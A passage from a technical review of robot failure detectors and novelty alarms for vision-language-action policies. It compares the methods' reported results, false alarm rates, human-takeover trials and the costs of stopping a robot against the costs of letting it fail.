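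The per-step network did worse than cosine distance on unseen VLABench tasks and worse than logpZO on seen kitchen tasks. The paper's own detector, in the last row, did best on unseen tasks in all three columns. It uses the same policy and outcome labels as the per-step network but doesn't treat every step of a failed rollout as a failure. Its training mainly requires the worst moment of a failed rollout to score higher than the worst moment of a successful one. It found signs of failure that the distances missed, which is good evidence that the embedding contained them.

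### Training on altered scenes

*SAFECAST* extends this approach to changes in the scene and the instruction. It adds contrast sets, which are rollouts with a deliberate change that leaves the goal the same. The visual sets in simulation include extra objects placed outside the robot's usual path. For the language sets, ChatGPT wrote three paraphrases of each instruction. The sets for a real arm also include clutter, new objects and combinations of visual and language changes.

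The policy then attempts the task again under the new conditions. Each new rollout gets its own outcome label because the change may turn a success into a failure. A filter removes altered rollouts whose arm movements nearly duplicate others, and the detector trains on the remaining altered rollouts together with the originals. A separate mixture of original and altered rollouts sets the conformal threshold. In the two-feature example, the classifier would train on successes and failures in front of many walls.

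The simulated tests used 2,406 LIBERO-Plus rollouts for each policy. The next table gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, averaged over tolerated false alarm rates from 10% to 90%.

| Contrast sets used for | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real | π0-FAST, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original detector) | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Training only | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
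| Threshold only | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| (Alarm in every rollout) | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Training on altered scenes improved F1 more than changing the threshold did in all four settings. Some of these scores mean little by themselves. The last row shows that with π0 on the real arm, an alarm that always sounds has a higher F1 than any of the detectors, because F1 gives no credit for staying silent during a success. At a tolerated false alarm rate of 10%, the full method raised F1 in that setting from 0.17 to 0.30, but it was still a weak detector.

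*SAFECAST* also reports areas under the ROC curve, but only over the range of false alarm rates that its thresholds reach. An area below 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that a detector is worse than chance, and the areas aren't comparable with the AUROCs in *SAFE*. The full method increased the area in all four settings, though the gain for OpenVLA was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Adding more kinds of change, such as new lighting, coloured tabletops and passive-voice instructions, generally did not help further. These tests did not include a density score.

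Contrast sets don't fully prevent a classifier from learning to detect the alteration instead of the failure. In the simulated training data for π0, the policy failed in 16 of 452 original rollouts (4%) and 15 of 87 altered ones (17%). A detector that flagged every altered rollout would catch 48% of the 31 failures with a 14% false alarm rate, without any information about what the robot did. Training therefore still rewards recognising the alteration. An engineer could reduce this effect by choosing or weighting rollouts so that the failure rate is the same with and without the alteration.

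Bhardwaj and colleagues show that a network of this kind can easily learn to recognise the alteration. Partway through simulated tasks, they blurred, recoloured or partly covered the images, or added noise to them. They apparently labelled rollouts by whether they had altered the images, not by whether the robot failed. Trained on these labels, the per-step network from *SAFE* classified single moments with an AUROC of 0.92 on the tasks in its training data and 0.94 on new tasks. On kinds of alteration it had not been trained on, its AUROC was 0.84. If alterations and failures mostly coincide in a data set, a high score doesn't show which of the two a detector has learned to recognise. Mahato and Ren's probe, which did much worse when a jittering camera replaced the black rectangle, may have learned to detect the rectangle instead of failure.

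In this experiment, the Mahalanobis distance, a density-based score, detected altered images better than the trained network on the original tasks, with an AUROC of 0.99. On new tasks, its AUROC fell to 0.86 and it lost this advantage. Ordinary images of a new task also look unusual, which probably makes the altered ones harder to pick out.

### Failures that nobody has recorded

Collecting enough failures to train a detector can take many attempts. The real-arm experiment in *SAFE* used 30 failed and 30 successful rollouts for each of 13 tasks, or 390 failures in total. If a policy fails 5% of the time, collecting 30 failures takes about 600 attempts per task, and some failures cause damage. Simulation can supply part of the data. In *SAFECAST*, a detector trained in simulation, with thresholds set on real rollouts, had an F1 of 0.52 on the real arm, compared with 0.48 for one trained only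 on the smaller set of real rollouts.

Even a larger data set may not include the next kind of failure. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) argue in *Robot-WATCHDOG* that nobody can define all failures in advance in an open-ended environment, and they build their monitor from successful demonstrations alone. The two-feature example could have a third feature that tracks how far a drawer has bent, again with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among successes. If no drawer bent in the training data, nothing in that data would lead a trained classifier to give this feature any weight. A rollout that bends a drawer badly, with a value of 5 on this feature, would then have the same log ratio as an ordinary success, −4.5, but a density score of 25, the highest in the example.

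*SAFE* and *SAFECAST* hold out tasks and scene changes, but not kinds of failure. A detector can do well on a new task because the robot fails there in a familiar way, as π0-FAST often did in LIBERO. To measure the risk of missing a new kind of failure, researchers could, for example, train a detector on dropped objects and missed grasps and test it on jammed drawers.

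## False alarms from harmless novelty: annotated recordings and takeover trials

A density score can flag a bent drawer that nobody recorded, but it can also flag a passer-by in the background for the same reason. Measuring how often that happens requires recordings with harmless oddities labelled separately from failures, and most data sets have no such labels. Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, tested a monitor based on Mahalanobis distances on 240 recordings of a crane. The crane worked normally in 80 of them, and the other 160 contained a collision or a weakened motor. They warn that a new but harmless operating condition, such as different terrain under a mobile robot, may set off false alarms, but their recordings can't be used to measure how many because every anomaly in them was a real fault.

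### Labelling harmless oddities

In *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, Rolland and colleagues, who also built *Robot-WATCHDOG*, introduce a monitor called FIDeL and a data set called BotFails, which labels both harmless anomalies and failures. BotFails covers six household tasks, such as making coffee, and four industrial ones, such as measuring a voltage. A person walking past in the background counts as a harmless anomaly, and a spilled cup counts as a failure. They also recorded a learned policy soldering with a real arm. In those recordings, stray screws on the work surface are harmless and a dropped soldering iron is a failure.

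FIDeL needs at most a few dozen successful demonstrations. It uses a general image encoder instead of the policy's own, and divides each camera frame into patches. For every patch and time step, it stores the average and the standard deviation of each feature across the demonstrations. The cost M of matching a new patch to a stored one is the distance between their features, with each feature divided by its standard deviation. FIDeL then looks for the cheapest way to match all the new patches to all the stored ones, and for the time step at which this is cheapest:

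$$\text{score} = \min_t \; \min_{\gamma} \sum_{p,\,p^*} \gamma_{p,p^*}\, M_t(p,p^*)$$

The weights γ are the shares of each new patch p* assigned to each stored patch p, and every patch must be used up exactly once. A cup slightly to the left of its usual place can still closely match a stored cup patch, but a stray screw has no close match. Because the method also searches over time steps, a robot doesn't look abnormal just for working slowly. This flexibility also means the score can miss small misalignments and misplaced objects.

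FIDeL's alarm thresholds are conformal and change over the task, like FAIL-Detect's, but each patch has its own. FIDeL flags a frame when more than a chosen share of patches exceed their thresholds.

The third stage runs only then. Qwen 2.5, a vision-language model, receives a task description, the current frame, the matching frame from a demonstration and a heatmap of the suspicious patches. It classifies the anomaly as harmless or as a failure.

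Rolland and colleagues first scored the detector on the soldering recordings with every anomaly labelled as a positive case. When they relabelled the harmless anomalies as normal, the true negative rate (TNR) fell by 23 percentage points, although the detector raised the same alarms. A drop of that size is possible only if at least 23% of the frames without a failure contained a harmless anomaly. The drop would therefore be smaller in recordings with fewer harmless anomalies, such as those from a tidier workshop.

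With the language-model filter, FIDeL reached a true positive rate of 85.8% and a true negative rate of 74.8%, apparently on the same soldering task. These rates are per frame, not per rollout. About a quarter of the frames without a failure still raised an alarm, but many of these alarms may belong to the same few incidents, so the share of successful rollouts that FIDeL would interrupt could be higher or lower than a quarter. The filter also dismissed a small number of real failures. It takes a lot of computation, so frequent false alarms from the first two stages would slow the monitor down.

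On BotFails, FIDeL was 17 points more accurate than existing methods at detecting failures. But a person operated the robot in all of those recordings, so no policy produced the failures. Someone who deliberately spills a cup may move differently from a policy that drifts off course. The recordings also contain no predicted actions, so they can't be used to test detectors that compare a policy's successive plans, such as STAC.

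The filter also receives no information about the policy, so it has no basis for treating the grey cloth in LIBERO as harmless for π0.5 but harmful for π0. It can supply common sense about which objects matter to a task, but not about whether a particular policy can handle them.

### Alarms that hand over control

Other researchers test alarms in trials in which an alarm prompts a person to take over and finish the task. The person's corrections then become training data for the policy. This is a form of DAgger, which trains a policy on expert actions in the states the policy itself reaches.

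Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, used separate alarms for novelty and risk. Their novelty score is the disagreement among five copies of the policy trained on different samples of the data, so it isn't a density score on an embedding. The risk score is one minus an estimate Q of the chance that the robot will reach its goal. A person takes over when

$$\text{Novelty}(s) > \delta \quad\text{or}\quad 1 - Q(s,a) > \beta$$

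The operator chooses a budget, such as 1% of time steps, and the method sets each threshold so that about that share of earlier states exceeds it. This limits how often the robot calls for help but does not measure how many calls are needed.

The main test used a simulated task in which an arm picks up a ring and threads it over a cylinder. Hoque and colleagues trained one policy with both alarms and two others with one alarm each. They tested each policy alone, and again with a person taking over when an alarm went off.

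| Alarm | Success alone | Success with help | Takeovers in the 20 assisted attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty only | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 30 |
| Risk only | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 12 |
| Either | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 27 |

The first two policies performed equally well without help, which makes their alarms easy to compare. Help at novelty alarms raised success from 49% to 90%, while help at risk alarms raised it only to 60%. The novelty alarm triggered more than twice as often, which accounts for some of the difference, but it clearly triggered at useful moments. The test favored the novelty alarm in one respect, because the policy received joint angles and the ring's position instead of images, so no tablecloth or passer-by could have set off the alarm.

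Disagreement among copies works badly when a task has several good solutions. One copy may push a block clockwise and another anticlockwise, even though both directions work. *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) avoids this problem by using the training loss of a single diffusion policy. The policy generates an action sequence, the monitor adds random noise to it, and the policy's network is used to remove the noise. If the network does so much less accurately than on the training data, the proposed actions fit poorly with what the policy learned for such observations. The score therefore measures how unusual the actions are given the observation, rather than how unusual the observation is.

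They compared the alarms on 100 rollouts per task, using policies that succeeded about half the time. Each table cell gives the true positive rate, then the false alarm rate.

| Task | Diff-DAgger | Disagreement only | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 88% / 23% | 81% / 69% | 95% / 79% |
| Pushing a block, one demonstrator | 83% / 8% | 100% / 89% | 100% / 98% |
| Pushing a block, two demonstrators | 100% / 48% | 29% / 10% | 58% / 34% |

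With one demonstrator, ThriftyDAgger caught every failure by raising an alarm in nearly every rollout. With two demonstrators who rotated the block in opposite directions, the disagreement alarm missed most failures. Diff-DAgger caught them all but raised false alarms in almost half of the successful rollouts. On a fourth task, plugging in a charger, Diff-DAgger had a TPR of 68% and a false alarm rate of 18%. The figures for the other two methods on that task can't all be right, because each method's listed accuracy falls outside the range between its TPR and TNR.

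In *EQC*, Zhang and colleagues label alarms by outcome alone. They argue that a policy may handle an unfamiliar scene perfectly well, and that taking over from it is then needless and disruptive. Their policy, EqC, gives each candidate action sequence x an energy E(x, z) that depends on the observation z. It starts from random noise x₀ and climbs the energy in K steps to its final choice x̂. Training determines how much energy should remain to be gained at each point along the way, given by a fixed function C. The alarm score is the average departure from that pattern:

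$$U = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left|\frac{E(\hat x,z)-E(x_k,z)}{\lVert \hat x-x_0\rVert^2}-C(\tau_k)\right|$$

Here τₖ measures how far step k has moved from the noise (0) to the final action (1). A person takes over when the score stays above a threshold for several updates in a row.

The evaluation pooled about 12,000 rollouts from the original LIBERO scenes and the seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus. It used a tenth of the rollouts to set the thresholds, with a target false alarm rate of about 10%, and the rest to measure the TPR and the actual false alarm rate. It used all the rollouts to compute the AUROC.

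| Policy | Score | AUROC | TPR | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Diff-DAgger | 0.843 | 61.3% | 10.2% |
| EqC | Diff-DAgger, adapted | 0.889 | 72.8% | 8.8% |
| EqC | Energy along the path (U) | 0.924 | 77.9% | 8.5% |
| EqC | Slope of the energy at the last step | 0.877 | 65.4% | 9.3% |
| EqC | Energy of the final action | 0.631 | 33.1% | 9.6% |

The first and third rows come from different policies, which fail in different rollouts. The fairer comparison is between 0.889 and 0.924, so more than half of the apparent improvement over Diff-DAgger came with the change of policy. The results are still good. The reported accuracy implies that EqC failed in about 29% of rollouts. If so, about 79% of its alarms would have been correct.

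None of these scores, nor any other in the paper's appendix, measures the density of an embedding. The closest is perhaps the energy of the final action, which measures how well an action suits an observation, not how rare the observation is. Zhang and colleagues' argument against novelty alarms may well be right, but their experiments don't test it. The false alarm rate of 8.5% also applies only to the mixture of familiar and altered scenes used to set the thresholds.

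Failures in ordinary scenes were still the hardest to catch early. With thresholds chosen in hindsight, alarms in failing rollouts went off with an average of 25% of the time limit remaining in the original LIBERO scenes, compared with 61% when the instruction was reworded.

The takeovers were useful for training. On a real robot that stacks blocks, EqC's success rose from 0% to 97% after people made 30 corrections in response to its alarms. It reached only 58% when a skilled operator chose when to step in. On a clothes-folding task, GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, made the corrections instead of a person after practising with the robot. Six of its corrections raised success from 30% to 100% in 20 trials. If this works more widely, a needless alarm could take up computing time instead of a person's attention.

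In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) replayed 40 moments from a simulated exploration task with and without a person's guidance, to find out what the robot would have done on its own. The robot explored an average of 7.7 square metres more with guidance. The same method could show which novelty alarms were needless.

### What needless alarms cost the operator

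Jiang and colleagues also measured how alarms affect people. Twenty participants supervised a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, as it explored an outdoor area, while also checking photographs of objects the robot had detected. Each participant completed three ten-minute sessions. One had no alerts. In another, a fixed rule sent an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. In the third, a trained network sent alerts when it predicted that the robot was stuck and that help would be useful.

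| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX questionnaire) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |

Multiplying the averages gives about eight useful and nine useless alerts per session with the fixed rule, compared with seven and four with the network. With the network, participants' workload was also significantly lower and the robot explored more. An alert could be useless even when the robot was stuck, if the person ignored it or gave poor guidance, so not every useless alert was a false alarm.

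Average workload was lower with the fixed rule than with no alerts, even though more than half of the rule's alerts were useless. Participants said the alerts spared them from watching the robot constantly.

The differences in trust were not significant. *When To Seek Help* (2024) even estimates that a robot can gain its supervisor's trust by asking for help with a difficult task. A request for help might seem equally sensible when the scene looks strange, but none of these studies tested that.

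The number of interruptions matters separately from the time spent helping. Hoque and colleagues write the supervisor's burden as

$$B = C\,(L + I)$$

where C is the number of takeovers, I is the average number of actions in each, and L is the time lost in switching between tasks. In their user study, ten people supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. SafeDAgger, an older method, interrupted them 22.1 times per session for a total of 234 actions. ThriftyDAgger interrupted them 7.9 times for 179 actions. If switching costs nothing, SafeDAgger's burden is 1.3 times as large. If each switch costs as much time as 20 actions, it is twice as large (676 against 337). Participants found 33 matching pairs of cards with ThriftyDAgger and 18 with SafeDAgger, and the robots completed 9.2 tasks instead of 3.0.

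Frequent false alarms can also change how people respond to correct ones. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the "cry wolf" phenomenon. Designers of safety systems set thresholds low to avoid missing anything, so most alarms are false, and operators respond more slowly or stop responding. The evidence from driving is mixed. In an experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings whether their reliability was high or low. The paper cites earlier simulator studies in which more false alarms reduced compliance, and others in which compliance hardly changed. In one cited study, false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system suffered less when it missed a hazard.

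That last result concerns the opposite mistake, assuming nothing is wrong because no alarm has sounded. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* calls trust in an alarm's silence "reliance" and the tendency to act when an alarm sounds "compliance". A novelty monitor can damage both, because people learn to ignore its alarms when harmless tablecloths set it off, and its silence falsely reassures them when the robot drops a cup in a familiar scene.

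Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts and fails in 50. Monitor A catches 90% of the failures and raises false alarms in half of the successes. Monitor B catches 60% and raises false alarms in 5%.

| | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 45 | 475 | 9% |
| Monitor B | 30 | 48 | 39% |

A prevents more failures than B if the operator responds to every alarm, but B prevents more if the operator responds to all of B's alarms and fewer than two thirds of A's. Real false alarm rates can be close to A's. FIPER raised an alarm in 35% of successful runs, even though it requires two alarms to agree.

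### The case for alarming on novelty anyway

A success in a new scene is weak evidence that the scene is safe. After n successes and no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If a robot has succeeded once with a new tablecloth, the bound is 95%. Ten successes in a row lower it to 26%, and it takes 59 to get it below 5%.

Scoring alarms by outcome can count justified stops as false alarms. Suppose a policy fails in 30% of attempts in some new setting, and a monitor stops every attempt. Seven out of ten stops will count as false alarms, but each may have been the right decision given what anyone could have known at the time. Likewise, a driver who slows down in fog may be right to do so even if no other car appears. A high false alarm rate shows that the alarm predicts individual outcomes poorly, which matters a great deal to the operator, but it doesn't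 by itself show that the stops were mistakes.

Predictors of failure also tend to be least reliable where the scene is new. Hoque and colleagues trust the risk estimate only near the states used to train it, so they let novelty trigger a takeover however low the estimated risk is. On the real arm, the detectors trained on outcomes in *SAFE* also lost most of their accuracy on new tasks. A low predicted risk in an unfamiliar scene may only reflect a lack of relevant data.

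Extra data are also most useful in new scenes. Lee and colleagues argue that when the aim is to collect demonstrations, a needless request for help does little harm, because the person still provides an ordinary demonstration. A missed failure is worse because the robot can end up far from any useful state. With the same number of demonstrations, policies trained on corrections at Diff-DAgger's alarms stacked real cubes in 80% of attempts, compared with 60% for policies trained on ordinary demonstrations. For loading bread into a toaster, the success rates were 95% and 80%. Each figure comes from only 20 attempts.

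This argument still holds if a novelty alarm only marks the recording for later review and lets the attempt continue. The engineer then learns whether the policy succeeds in the new setting and, if it does, gains a successful rollout for training. Adding that rollout to the monitor's reference set also makes similar alarms less likely, but failures in the new setting may then look familiar too. If the policy succeeds only half the time with the new tablecloth, including those successes in the reference set may suppress a useful warning.

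### Weighing a stop against a failure

Let s be the cost of stopping the robot and bringing in a person, f the cost of a failure, and p the chance of failure if the robot continues. If the person prevents a share e of the failures, stopping is worthwhile when

$$p\,e\,f > s, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{s}{e\,f}$$

Whether a robot should stop when it sees the grey cloth in LIBERO depends on its policy. If help always works (e = 1) and a failure is three times as bad as a stop, stopping is better when the chance of failure is above 33%. On the long tasks, π0 failed in 21% of attempts without the cloth and 57% with it, so it should stop. Over 100 attempts with the cloth, its failures would be as bad as 171 stops, which is worse than stopping all 100 times. On the set of tasks where π0.5 did worst, it failed in 18% of attempts without the cloth and 22% with it. This policy should continue,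 because its failures over 100 attempts with the cloth would be only as bad as 66 stops.

An alarm is useful only when it changes the decision. With π0, the cloth changes the decision when a failure is between 1.8 and 4.8 times as bad as a stop. Below that range the robot should always continue, and above it a person should supervise every attempt, with or without the cloth. With π0.5, the range is only 4.5 to 5.6, so even a perfect detector of the cloth would be nearly useless to the operator for almost any severity of failure. In the earlier example of 1,000 rollouts, 40% of the alarms were correct, so stopping at every alarm is worthwhile when a failure is more than 2.5 times as bad as a stop.

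A late alarm lowers e, so a failure has to be worse to justify a stop. If the gripper has already dropped the cup in half of the failures by the time a person arrives, the failure has to be twice as bad to justify the same stop.

Stopping at every novelty makes most sense when a robot could injure someone or break something expensive, rarely encounters new scenes, and has an operator nearby. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias of an Automated Target Recognition System* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) describes the same reasoning among designers of software that searches sonar images for underwater mines, who accept many false alarms to avoid missing a mine. For a robot that sorts plastic bottles in a busy room, recording the novelty and carrying on is usually better, because a dropped bottle may be less of a problem than the interruption. A trained failure detector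 can determine when a robot stops in settings where the detector has been tested, and novelty alarms can be used in other settings.

The right rule for a scene can change as more trials are recorded. If a failure is 20 times as bad as a stop, stopping is better when the chance of failure is above 5%. The engineer could at first stop the robot whenever a new tablecloth appears, run supervised trials with that tablecloth, and remove the alarm for it after 59 successes in a row.
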